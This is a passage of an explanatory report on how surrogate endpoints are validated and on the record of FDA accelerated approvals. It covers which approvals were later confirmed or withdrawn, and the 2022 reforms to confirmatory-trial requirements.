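The trial-level R² comes from a regression of treatment effects on the outcome against treatment effects on the marker, with each trial as a data point. It is the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the marker effects account for. No single trial needs a significant effect on either measure, because the estimate depends on how the two effects vary together across trials. Companies that run many online experiments can fit the same kind of regression across them.

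Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. Because four trials are too few to estimate a correlation, the researchers treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave them 50 units. For time to progression as a marker of survival, the trial-level R-squared was 0.94 and the individual-level R-squared was 0.89. They concluded that the marker could replace survival, though the gain would be modest because most patients died within a year of progression. They also applied the method to 36 centres in the eye trial, using reading ability at six months as a marker of reading ability at one year. The trial-level R-squared was 0.69 and the individual-level R-squared was 0.48. They judged these values too low, even though the marker and the outcome were the same test taken six months apart.

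The ovarian result is weaker evidence than 0.94 suggests. All four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the analysis can't show whether the relationship would hold for a different drug. Many of the units were also tiny, with as few as two patients, so their estimated effects are mostly noise, and the noise in the two estimates is itself correlated because it comes from the same patients. Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, gives the size of the distortion. If $R$ is the true trial-level correlation, $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimation errors, and $\kappa$ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true effects (taken here as equal for both measures), the correlation an analyst observes is

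$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1+\kappa} + \frac{\rho\,\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

With invented values of $R = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 4$, the observed correlation is 0.78, so a nearly useless marker looks fairly good. Buyse and colleagues also fitted a model that separates noise from real differences between units. It gave 0.95, with a standard error almost six times as large. Burzykowski calls validation across centres "problematic".

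A single trial can also greatly change the estimated R-squared and slope. Burzykowski lists ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients, for which the trial-level R-squared between progression-free and overall survival was 0.93, or 0.98 after correction for estimation error. In one of them, with only 148 patients, the hazard ratios were about 0.25 for progression and 0.30 for death. No other trial had a progression hazard ratio below 0.65. Refitting the line to the other nine trials lowers the uncorrected R-squared from 0.93 to 0.55 and the slope from 0.82 to 0.57.

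An agency that uses a cut-off could therefore change its verdict because of one small trial. The German institute IQWiG, which assesses medical evidence, treats a trial-level correlation of 0.85 or more as strong and 0.7 or less as weak, according to *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*. By these cut-offs, the colorectal correlation is strong with the small trial (0.96) but falls between strong and weak without it (0.74). The checkpoint inhibitor correlations from the first section, 0.57 and 0.42, are both weak.

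### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed calculating the smallest treatment effect on the marker that predicts a non-zero effect on the final outcome. This threshold is in the same units as the effect on the marker measured in a trial, so a regulator can compare the two directly when judging a particular drug. An R-squared does not allow that comparison.

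The following example is invented. Suppose that across past trials of a cancer the log hazard ratio for survival has averaged 0.5 times the log hazard ratio for progression, and that individual trials scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.10. For a new drug the predicted effect on survival, with its 95% interval, is

$$\ln \mathrm{HR}_{\text{survival}} = 0.5 \ln \mathrm{HR}_{\text{progression}} \pm 1.96 \times 0.10$$

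A benefit means a hazard ratio below 1, or a log hazard ratio below 0. The whole interval is below 0 only if

$$0.5 \ln \mathrm{HR}_{\text{progression}} + 0.196 < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \mathrm{HR}_{\text{progression}} < e^{-0.392} \approx 0.68$$

So the surrogate threshold effect is a progression hazard ratio of about 0.68.

| Hazard ratio for progression | Predicted hazard ratio for survival | 95% prediction interval |
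|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 to 1.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.735 to 1.09 |
| 0.68 (the threshold) | 0.82 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.86 |

Even if a trial shows a highly significant result for a drug that cuts the rate of progression by a fifth, the model's interval for its effect on the death rate runs from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of 9%. The model gives about an 87% chance that the drug reduces the death rate, which might be enough for provisional approval but not for final approval.

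The threshold depends heavily on the scatter. If its standard deviation were 0.05, a progression hazard ratio of 0.82 would be enough, but if it were 0.20, the hazard ratio would have to be 0.46. R-squared also depends on how much the effects on progression varied across the past trials. With the same line, scatter and threshold, R-squared in this example would be 0.20 if the log hazard ratios for progression had a standard deviation of 0.1 across those trials, and 0.90 if that standard deviation were 0.6.

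The example is simpler than a real analysis in several ways, and most of them make the threshold too easy to reach:

- *The new trial's own error.* It treats the drug's effect on progression as exact. If the trial recorded 300 progression events, the uncertainty in its result would move the threshold from 0.68 to about 0.64.
- *The error in the line.* Someone estimated the slope and the scatter from a limited number of trials. With ten trials the multiplier should be 2.31 instead of 1.96, which alone moves the threshold to about 0.63, and uncertainty in the slope moves it further.
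- *An intercept of zero.* The line assumes that a drug with no effect on progression has no effect on survival. A drug with toxic side effects would break that assumption.
- *Any benefit counts.* The threshold is for a survival effect better than nothing. Ruling out a trivial effect would take a larger improvement in progression.

The prediction intervals that Buyse and colleagues derive include the first two sources of error, but no formula accounts for the possibility that the line doesn't apply to the new drug.

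### How much evidence lies behind accepted markers

Agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for commonly rank the evidence for a surrogate in three levels, which *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes. The lowest is a plausible biological mechanism, the next is an association between marker and outcome across patients, and the highest is an association between treatment effects on the marker and on the outcome in randomised trials.

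Many markers that regulators accept lack the strongest kind of published evidence. For *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, Wallach and colleagues (2024) took 37 markers for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer from the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints for adults. For each marker, they searched publications up to March 2023 for meta-analyses of clinical trials (studies that pool the results of earlier trials) that measured how well treatment effects on the marker tracked effects on clinical outcomes. They found none for 22 of the 37 markers (59%). They found at least one for each of the other 15, but few of these meta-analyses reported a strong association.

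The 22 markers are untested rather than disproven, and FDA may have seen unpublished trial data. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, agency officials had earlier said that traditional approvals based on surrogates usually rested, at a minimum, on meta-analyses linking the marker to clinical outcomes. Based on the public record, most of the markers in the review don't meet that standard.

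*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) reviewed cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises on the treatments that England's health service should fund. It identified 37 possible surrogates in the selected appraisals, but the appraisal documents explicitly reported a measure of association for only 6 of them, 3 of which came from a single appraisal. Two of those three measures don't test whether a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on survival. One compares responders with non-responders, and shows that patients with no cancer in the tissue removed at surgery had about half the death rate of the others. The other is a correlation of 0.82 between median event-free survival and median overall survival. Medians can move together across trials because some trials enrolled healthier patients, even if the treatments' effects on the two endpoints are unrelated.

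The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* gives two examples of how trial protocols justify a marker. One protocol cites the correlation between the speed of the pulse wave in the arteries and later heart disease, which the guideline describes as less than the best evidence. The other cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials that relates reductions in systolic blood pressure to reductions in cardiovascular events and deaths.

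### Why a validated marker may fail for a new class of drug

A fitted line summarises the drugs used to fit it. Suppose that, in the invented example, a new class of drug has a toxic effect that raises the death rate by 15%, whatever it does to progression. A drug of this class at the threshold would have an expected survival hazard ratio of 0.95 instead of 0.82. Nobody could predict this from the original data, because none of the earlier drugs had that side effect. The scatter of 0.10 measures how much the earlier drugs differed from each other, and a new class may differ from them by more.

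A marker can rank two vaccines wrongly even when they are of the same general type and target the same disease. Fleming (2023), in *Biomarkers and Replacement Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, describes a Swedish trial with 10,000 subjects that tested two such vaccines against whooping cough. The one that produced the stronger antibody response to two proteins of the bacterium prevented only 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. Fleming suggests that immune responses to other components of the vaccines, or how long protection lasted, explain why the vaccine with the weaker antibody response protected better.

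How well a marker predicts the effect on the outcome also varies between cancers and treatments. In stomach cancer, the GASTRIC collaboration pooled 20 trials with 4,069 patients and found only a moderate correlation between effects on progression-free and overall survival, so it could not validate progression-free survival as a surrogate (Oba, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020). In head and neck cancer, Burzykowski reports R-squared values from 0.52 to 0.96, depending on the marker and on whether the trials tested radiotherapy or added chemotherapy to it.

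Fleming concludes that no marker is a generic surrogate for a disease, and he describes validated surrogates as rare. He gives two examples. The evidence for disease-free survival after colon cancer surgery comes from 18 randomised comparisons, all of treatments built on the drug fluorouracil. The evidence for blood pressure comes from trials with more than 500,000 patients and five classes of drug. A new class is less likely to contradict the blood pressure evidence, because the five classes lower pressure in different ways and the relationship between the effect on pressure and the effect on the outcome held across them. Burzykowski recommends validating across a range of treatment classes for this reason. If the classes do differ, pooling them increases the scatter and makes the threshold harder to reach, which is appropriate when judging a new class.

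Even then, applying the line to a new treatment takes what Buyse and colleagues call a "leap of faith", which they say has to rest mainly on biology. Freedman and colleagues suggested that a marker validated for one treatment can serve for others that are thought to act through the same pathway. This rule is sensible, but it covers only a treatment's intended effect, and torcetrapib failed because of an unintended one.

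### The objection that full validation asks too much

Many statisticians think Prentice's criteria are too strict to require every surrogate to meet them. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls them conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, a 2026 paper on the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, says single-trial methods in general may work well only in ideal settings. A real marker is unlikely to capture all of a treatment's effect, but one that captures most of it can still lead to good decisions.

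Requiring trial-level evidence is more reasonable, but it takes a long history of trials. When Buyse and colleagues simulated sets of 10 trials whose effects varied little, they could fit their full model in only 44% of the runs, compared with 98% for sets of 50 trials. The first effective drug for a disease has no history of successful trials to draw on, and a disease with a few hundred patients may never have one. A strict rule could also delay the use of a good marker. Viral load in HIV, which Fleming came to accept only later, had begun to replace clinical outcomes in AIDS trials by the late 1990s.

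Reviewers of gene therapies for rare diseases face this problem. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (2025) distinguishes biological validation, which establishes why a marker should matter, from regulatory validation, which needs trials showing that the marker captures the treatment's effect. For many rare diseases, only biological validation is feasible.

Fleming accepts "reasonably likely" surrogates as a lower tier but sets conditions for them. The marker should reflect the treatment's effect on the main mechanism by which the disease does harm. The treatment should have no large adverse effects that the marker misses. Its effect on the marker should be strong and durable enough to predict a meaningful benefit, and whatever is known about the clinical outcome should agree with that prediction. Anyone can examine these conditions without a set of 50 trials, although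 doctors got the second one wrong with encainide and flecainide.

The objection is strongest for rare diseases and first treatments. It is much weaker for a common disease with dozens of finished trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, because researchers only have to pool the existing results.

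## Drugs approved on surrogate endpoints: which held up and which failed

An accelerated approval is a forecast, which the company is supposed to check afterwards in a confirmatory trial.

Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public FDA data to list the 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. An indication is one approved use, so a drug approved for three cancers counts three times. For the 46 indications approved from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up, they checked whether confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

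Trials had shown longer or better life for 20 of the 46 indications (43%). They had shown neither benefit for 19 (41%), and 7 (15%) still had no result after a median of 6.3 years. FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least 9 conversions came without such proof. Another 10 indications had left the market.

Liu and colleagues also found that, of all 48 conversions in the longer period, 19 were based on survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on response rate. FDA converted the remaining approval although its confirmatory trial was negative. The study's widely quoted figure, that 60% of conversions relied on surrogates, counts all 29 conversions not based on survival, including the one with the negative trial.

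Other counts look similar. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 cancer indications approved from 2012 to 2020. Of these, 27 had a proven survival benefit, 30 did not, and the benefit of the other 33 was unknown. There is less evidence outside cancer. Craven (2025), in *Study*, describes a survey by Liu and colleagues of 50 vaccines and other products approved from 2013 to 2024. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, 10 of them again on surrogate endpoints. Three had been withdrawn, and 28 were still provisional.

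### Objections to the count

The angriest reply was a signed commentary in the trade publication BioCentury, *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*. It points out that FDA had never made conversion to regular approval depend on longer survival. A drug may extend survival even if no trial has shown it. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which narrows the gap between the groups, and a survival trial could take a decade in a slow cancer that already has good treatments.

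This complaint is fair about the headlines, some of which called the drugs useless, but weaker about the study, which measured what the trials had demonstrated. The study also assessed quality of life as well as survival. Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research, in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, that for less aggressive cancers he would emphasise good quality-of-life data, which doesn't take ten years to collect. Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* notes that the study relied on published survival and quality-of-life data, which may overstate the benefit. On the other hand, the 43% is a share of all the indications, including those with unfinished trials. Of the 39 indications with a result, 20 (51%) showed a benefit.

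Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, object to scoring drugs yes or no. A drug scores "no" if it fails to beat existing treatment by a statistically significant margin, often in patients who are less ill than those it was first approved for. A drug that few people take also counts as much as one that many take. Patterson and colleagues prefer a model by Benedict and colleagues, which estimates that earlier access gave about 911,000 cancer patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life (range 148,000 to 368,000), or about three and a half months per patient.

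Patterson and colleagues work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, and their life-year figure is a forecast from trial results. Still, both findings can be true, because a few excellent drugs with many users could supply most of the life-years while half the approvals supplied none. The life-year figure is useful for judging the whole programme, while the 43% is closer to what a patient or auditor needs to judge one new approval.

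*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the drug company Genentech, found that most of the solid-tumour drugs it examined were associated with better outcomes in ordinary practice than existing treatments. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so differences between the patient groups may explain some of the improvement.

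### The totals so far

By early May 2026, FDA had converted 124 accelerated approvals for cancer to regular approval and withdrawn 31 since the programme began in 1992, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). It has since converted one use of selpercatinib and withdrawn one of lurbinectedin, bringing the totals to 125 conversions and at least 32 withdrawals. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, counted another 56 awaiting confirmation. About four in five of the decided cases were therefore converted. That share looks much better than 43% because a drug can be converted on progression-free survival or response rate.

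FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) has 333 entries across all diseases up to June 2025. It lists applications, so the tablet and liquid forms of one drug can appear separately.

These totals also leave out most of the cancer drugs that FDA approves on surrogate endpoints. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes an analysis of 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults from 2006 to 2025. Most were regular approvals for wider uses, based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval carries no duty to confirm the benefit, so we may never learn whether those drugs delivered the benefit predicted from the surrogates.

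### Two approvals that held up

Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer caused by a fused gene whose protein the drug blocks. The FDA approved it in 2001 on surrogate endpoints and gave it full approval two years later on progression-free survival. IRIS, a trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients, compared imatinib with the older treatment. After 18 months, the abnormal chromosome that carries the gene had disappeared from the sampled bone marrow cells of 76% of patients in the imatinib group and 15% of those on the older treatment.

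Ten years after the trial began, 83% of the imatinib group and 79% of the control group were alive. The gap is small because two-thirds of the control patients had switched to imatinib. As BioCentury points out, that comparison alone would make one of the most successful cancer drugs look mediocre. The marker also had unusually good support at the time of approval, because the fused gene causes the disease and imatinib's effect was far larger than any older drug's.

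Pembrolizumab, a checkpoint inhibitor, has had more mixed results. FDA lists 15 of its uses under *Verified Clinical Benefit* and two under *Withdrawn*. Its first approval, in September 2014, was based on a trial in which about 24% of patients with advanced melanoma responded. FDA converted that approval 15 months later, after the death rate in a randomised trial was about a third lower on pembrolizumab than on ipilimumab, an older checkpoint inhibitor. In small cell lung cancer, 19% of 83 patients responded, and FDA approved that use in June 2019. In the confirmatory trial, the death rate was 20% lower than in the control group, but the result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance set in advance. The use had been withdrawn by March 2021. Similar response rates were thus followed by a clear survival gain in one cancer and a doubtful one in the other, which fits the weak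 trial-level association between response and survival for these drugs.

In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmation came sooner for drugs that had shown a substantial benefit in their first trial, that had no serious safety warning, and whose confirmatory trial had already started at approval. Even so, a quarter of the drugs had a low benefit score when the FDA converted them to full approval.

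The approvals below did not hold up. The time is how long each drug was approved for that use.

| Drug and use | Approved | Withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab, breast cancer | February 2008 | November 2011 | 3 years 9 months |
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | April 2023 | 12 years 2 months |
| Idelalisib, two slow-growing lymphomas | July 2014 | February 2022 | 7 years 7 months |
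| Copanlisib, follicular lymphoma | September 2017 | March 2024 | 6 years 6 months |
| Duvelisib, follicular lymphoma | September 2018 | December 2021 | 3 years 3 months |
| Lurbinectedin, small cell lung cancer | June 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 3 months |
| Umbralisib, two slow-growing lymphomas | February 2021 | May 2022 | 1 year 4 months |
| Aducanumab, Alzheimer's disease | June 2021 | November 2024 | 3 years 5 months |

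### The marker moved and the outcome did not

Bevacizumab blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. In E2100, the trial behind its breast cancer approval, 722 women with metastatic disease took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Median progression-free survival was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 months without. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

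In two further trials, which combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs, the gain in progression-free survival shrank to one to three months. Pooling all three trials gives a hazard ratio of 0.64 for progression and 0.97 for death. The drug also caused dangerous high blood pressure, bleeding and, in a few women, heart failure or a perforated bowel. The FDA commissioner withdrew the breast cancer approval over the maker's objections.

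Much of this was visible in 2008. FDA already had the survival figures from E2100, and its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. The doctors in the trial knew which women were taking bevacizumab, and that knowledge can influence how they judge progression. The gain of almost six months also came from a single trial. An unusually large effect is likely to be partly luck, so a repeat trial will tend to find a smaller one.

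FDA did not follow this pattern consistently. It also granted bevacizumab accelerated approval for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In a later trial, the drug delayed progression from 1.5 months to 4.2 but did not lengthen survival, and in December 2017 FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval. The decision is defensible, because glioblastoma has few other treatments and delaying its growth may spare patients some symptoms. Still, FDA can convert one approval and withdraw another after much the same trial result.

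The most recent case is lurbinectedin, which the FDA approved for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum chemotherapy. In a trial of 105 patients with no comparison group, tumours shrank in 35%, and the responses lasted a median of 5.3 months. The confirmatory trial, LAGOON, enrolled 724 people and compared the drug, alone and at a lower dose with irinotecan, against the doctor's choice of topotecan or irinotecan. Median survival was 8.7 months on lurbinectedin alone, 10.9 on the combination and 10.7 on chemotherapy (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

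Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, reported a hazard ratio for death of 1.19 for lurbinectedin alone, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.48. At best, then, the drug lowers the death rate by about 4%. Severe side effects occurred in 35% of patients on the drug and 64% on chemotherapy, so some patients might reasonably have preferred it. The company pointed out that LAGOON, unlike the first trial, included people whose cancer had reached the brain or spinal cord. They did much worse on the drug than on chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 1.79. Without them the ratio was still 1.11, so including them doesn't explain why the trial failed to show a benefit.

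A response rate of 35% means little without knowing how many tumours would have shrunk on the chemotherapy those patients would otherwise have had. Anyone could have pointed this out in 2020, and the usual answer was to compare the new drug with results from older trials. According to Jazz Pharmaceuticals, the control group in LAGOON did better than past results, so that comparison would have made the drug look better than it should have.

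Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who have had an earlier preterm birth, failed to show even an effect on the surrogate in its confirmatory trial. In an earlier trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo. FDA treated delivery before 37 weeks as a surrogate for whether the baby survives in good health. In the confirmatory trial, PROLONG, which had 1,708 women, about 23% on Makena and 22% on placebo delivered before 37 weeks. The share of babies who died or had a serious complication was 5.6% with Makena and 5.0% with placebo.

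The designers of the first trial had expected about 37% of the placebo group to deliver early. The women on Makena delivered early at about that rate, and the women on placebo did so far more often. The simplest explanation is that the placebo group was, by chance, at unusually high risk, since more of those women had had several earlier preterm births. In 2006, before the drug was approved, most of FDA's advisers thought that delivery before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate. Once approved, the drug stayed on sale for twelve years.

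### The treatment did harm that the marker could not show

PI3K is an enzyme that many blood cancers need in order to grow. Between 2014 and 2021, FDA approved four drugs that block it for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of the immune system. In trials without a comparison group, 42% to 59% of patients responded.

The drugs also attack healthy immune cells. In 2016 Gilead, the maker of idelalisib, stopped six trials that combined it with other drugs, because patients taking it were dying more often, many of them of infections. In three of those trials combined, 7.4% of patients on idelalisib had died, against 3.5% on placebo. FDA also saw signs of a higher risk of death with umbralisib, in a chronic lymphocytic leukaemia trial where a combination that included the drug raised median progression-free survival from 17.9 months to 31.9. If that risk was real, this was an instance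 of the surrogate paradox in a trial that measured the marker well.

In April 2022 FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that the agency should require randomised evidence for future PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers. By then the companies had withdrawn, or were about to withdraw, three of the four approved drugs from use in follicular lymphoma. Gilead said it could not find enough patients for idelalisib's confirmatory trial, so nobody measured the drug's effect on survival in the patients it was approved for.

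Idelalisib went on sale with the FDA's most serious type of warning, covering deaths from liver damage, severe diarrhoea and inflamed lungs. The approval trials could not show whether these deaths outweighed the drug's benefit. That would have taken a control group, as it did with the antiarrhythmic drugs. People with slow-growing lymphoma often live for many years, so a drug that kills a few per cent of them must have a large benefit to make up for those deaths.

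In 2020, FDA approved tazemetostat on response rates, first for a rare sarcoma and then for follicular lymphoma. Its maker withdrew it in 2026 because patients taking it had an increased rate of new blood cancers, and FDA announced that its risks outweighed its benefits. The original label had warned of second cancers. These cancers can take years to develop, so a short trial would have caught only the earliest, and the scans used to measure the sarcoma would not have been designed to detect them.

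### The marker itself was in dispute

Aducanumab clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two identical large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen analysed the full data, it found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined 2% more than those on placebo.

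In November 2020 FDA asked its advisers whether EMERGE could count as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. FDA then gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, by 71% in EMERGE and 59% in ENGAGE.

Unlike in the other cases, two trials had already measured the clinical outcome. Their results conflicted, although the marker improved a great deal in both. The ENGAGE patients lost well over half their plaque and did no better than those on placebo. Fleming's conditions for a "reasonably likely" surrogate include agreement with the known clinical results, and a reader of the file could have seen in 2021 that plaque reduction did not meet this condition. Amyloid scans also don't measure brain swelling, which about a third of patients on the high dose had, usually without symptoms.

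Biogen ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result and stopped selling aducanumab in 2024, citing other priorities. FDA lists the application as withdrawn that November. Amyloid may still prove a useful marker. FDA gave lecanemab, another drug that clears it, accelerated approval in January 2023 and converted this to traditional approval six months later. In a trial of 1,795 people, lecanemab had slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference that small. Even if the dispute is settled in favour of amyloid, aducanumab's approval will look more lucky than well founded, because FDA did not have lecanemab's result when it decided.

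### The confirming trial tested something else

In 30 of the 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval that Liu and colleagues examined, FDA gave regular approval for a different use. Usually the trial had moved to patients at an earlier stage of treatment. According to FDA's *Project Confirm*, this is because patients who can already get a drug have little reason to join a trial that might put them in the control group.

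A trial that tests a drug in a different regimen or in different patients may not show whether it helps the patients it was first approved for. Lurbinectedin had one such trial fail and another succeed. The failure of ATLANTIS, which preceded LAGOON, became public less than six months after the drug's 2020 approval. According to The Pharma Letter's *PharmaMar punished as Zepzelca Phase III study disappoints*, ATLANTIS tested lurbinectedin at 2.0 milligrams per square metre of body surface together with doxorubicin, whereas the approved treatment was lurbinectedin alone at 3.2. The result was therefore weak evidence about the treatment doctors were prescribing, and the drug remained in use for almost six more years. In the successful trial, adding lurbinectedin to an immune drug cut the death rate by 27% among patients who had just finished their first chemotherapy. FDA approved that use in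 2025, and the approval still stands.

Copanlisib failed in a similar way. It was approved for use alone in patients who had relapsed at least twice, but the confirmatory trial added it to standard drug combinations, and progression-free survival did not improve. Pembrolizumab was approved for people with small cell lung cancer who had already tried at least two treatments, but its trial tested it with chemotherapy in previously untreated patients.

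BioCentury quotes Richard Pazdur, who led FDA's cancer centre, as saying that "a failed trial does not mean a failed drug." This is sometimes true. FDA approved gefitinib for lung cancer in 2003, and it then failed to extend survival in a broad group of patients. Researchers later found that it works well in people whose tumours have a particular mutation, and FDA approved it again for them in 2015. But companies can also use this argument to defend bad drugs. If a company's confirmatory trial tests a different use from the approved one, the company can cite a positive result as support for the drug and explain away a negative one by pointing to the difference.

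An auditor can check the required trial's design on the day of approval, because FDA sets it out when it grants the approval. The requirements on FDA's *Ongoing* list vary widely. For epcoritamab in an aggressive lymphoma, FDA required a trial comparing the drug alone with standard treatments, with survival as the main endpoint. Sevabertinib is approved for lung cancer patients who have already had treatment, but its trial enrols people who have had none for advanced disease. For the cell therapy Breyanzi in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, FDA asked for a trial of 50 treated patients with no comparison group, measuring how many respond and for how long. That trial can make the estimated response rate more precise, but it uses the same marker as the approval and cannot show whether patients live longer.

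## Approving provisionally and confirming later

FDA sets the requirements for confirmatory trials under rules that Congress rewrote in 2022, after many of those trials had run late. The accelerated approval programme dates from 1992, when people with HIV could not wait for the usual trials. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a paper for a US institute that assesses the value of drugs, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) say that the programme was created to solve a timing problem but now solves an economic one too. A small company can start earning revenue from a drug years before it could show that patients live longer.

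### The rules

Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency must consider how severe and rare the disease is, and whether patients have other treatments.

The two halves of that standard require different levels of evidence. A company needs substantial evidence, as for any other drug, that its product changes the marker. FDA can judge the link between marker and benefit on much weaker evidence, such as epidemiology or the biology of the disease, without a controlled trial. Congress put no number on "reasonably likely", so a reviewer who would accept a one-in-three chance of benefit and one who wants two in three can both claim to be applying the law.

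The FDA can choose whether to require a confirmatory trial, but it must publish its reasons if it doesn't. When it requires one, it must set the conditions by the date of approval. These can include the trial's protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date.

Congress added several of these provisions in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. Some companies had enrolled no patients, or had not settled a protocol, more than a year after approval, according to *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or to start within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and a council of officials oversees the programme.

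The law doesn't define "underway". In March 2024 FDA refused to approve Regeneron's antibody odronextamab, citing the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials. A Regeneron executive complained that the industry needed to know what "well underway" meant, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* FDA addressed the question in January 2025 with draft non-binding recommendations, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, a trial counts if it has a realistic completion date, the company can show progress towards that date, and enrolment has begun. FDA may waive the requirement in some cases, such as when the trial depends on a future event, according to OncLive (2025). A trial with only a few patients could satisfy the enrolment condition, so a lot depends on how strictly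 FDA applies the other two.

The reform also changed how FDA takes a drug away. Until 2023 the procedure was undefined, except that the company had a right to a hearing first, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). FDA may now use a faster procedure on any of four grounds:

- the company has not pursued the required trial with due diligence;
- the trial has failed to verify the benefit;
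- other evidence shows that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective;
- the company has put out false or misleading promotional material.

Before withdrawing an approval, FDA must give the company notice and an explanation, offer it a meeting and a written appeal, take public comments and publish its response to them. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks for one and no committee has already advised on the withdrawal. FDA first used this procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma.

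The steps for withdrawing an approval have no time limits of their own. A failed trial does not automatically end an approval either, because the law allows FDA to withdraw it but does not require it to. FDA was therefore able to keep bevacizumab on the market for glioblastoma after a trial showed no survival gain.

### Why confirmation runs late

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (September 2022), the US health department's inspector general's office reported that 104 of the 278 applications granted accelerated approval since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The office estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the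 18 drugs with overdue trials.

A count by Deshmukh and colleagues, which RAPS describes, looks worse because it includes trials that finished late. Of 177 required trials for indications approved from 2012 to mid-2021, 54% missed their due date. Manufacturers had reported a delay in advance for only 8% of the late trials, so the missed deadline was usually the first public sign of trouble.

More recent figures are smaller. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, with a median delay of 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late. The reform may explain the smaller figures, but they aren't directly comparable with the inspector general's, which counted applications rather than individual requirements. One of the overdue trials is of adagrasib, a lung cancer drug for which Dardouri and DiStefano estimate that about 35,000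 Americans are eligible.

Delays in post-approval studies extend beyond accelerated approval. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, an analysis for KFF Health News, Hilzenrath (2026) found that hundreds of the studies FDA ordered after approving drugs and devices were delayed, some by more than a decade. His main example is Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. FDA approved it in 2021 and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to measure.

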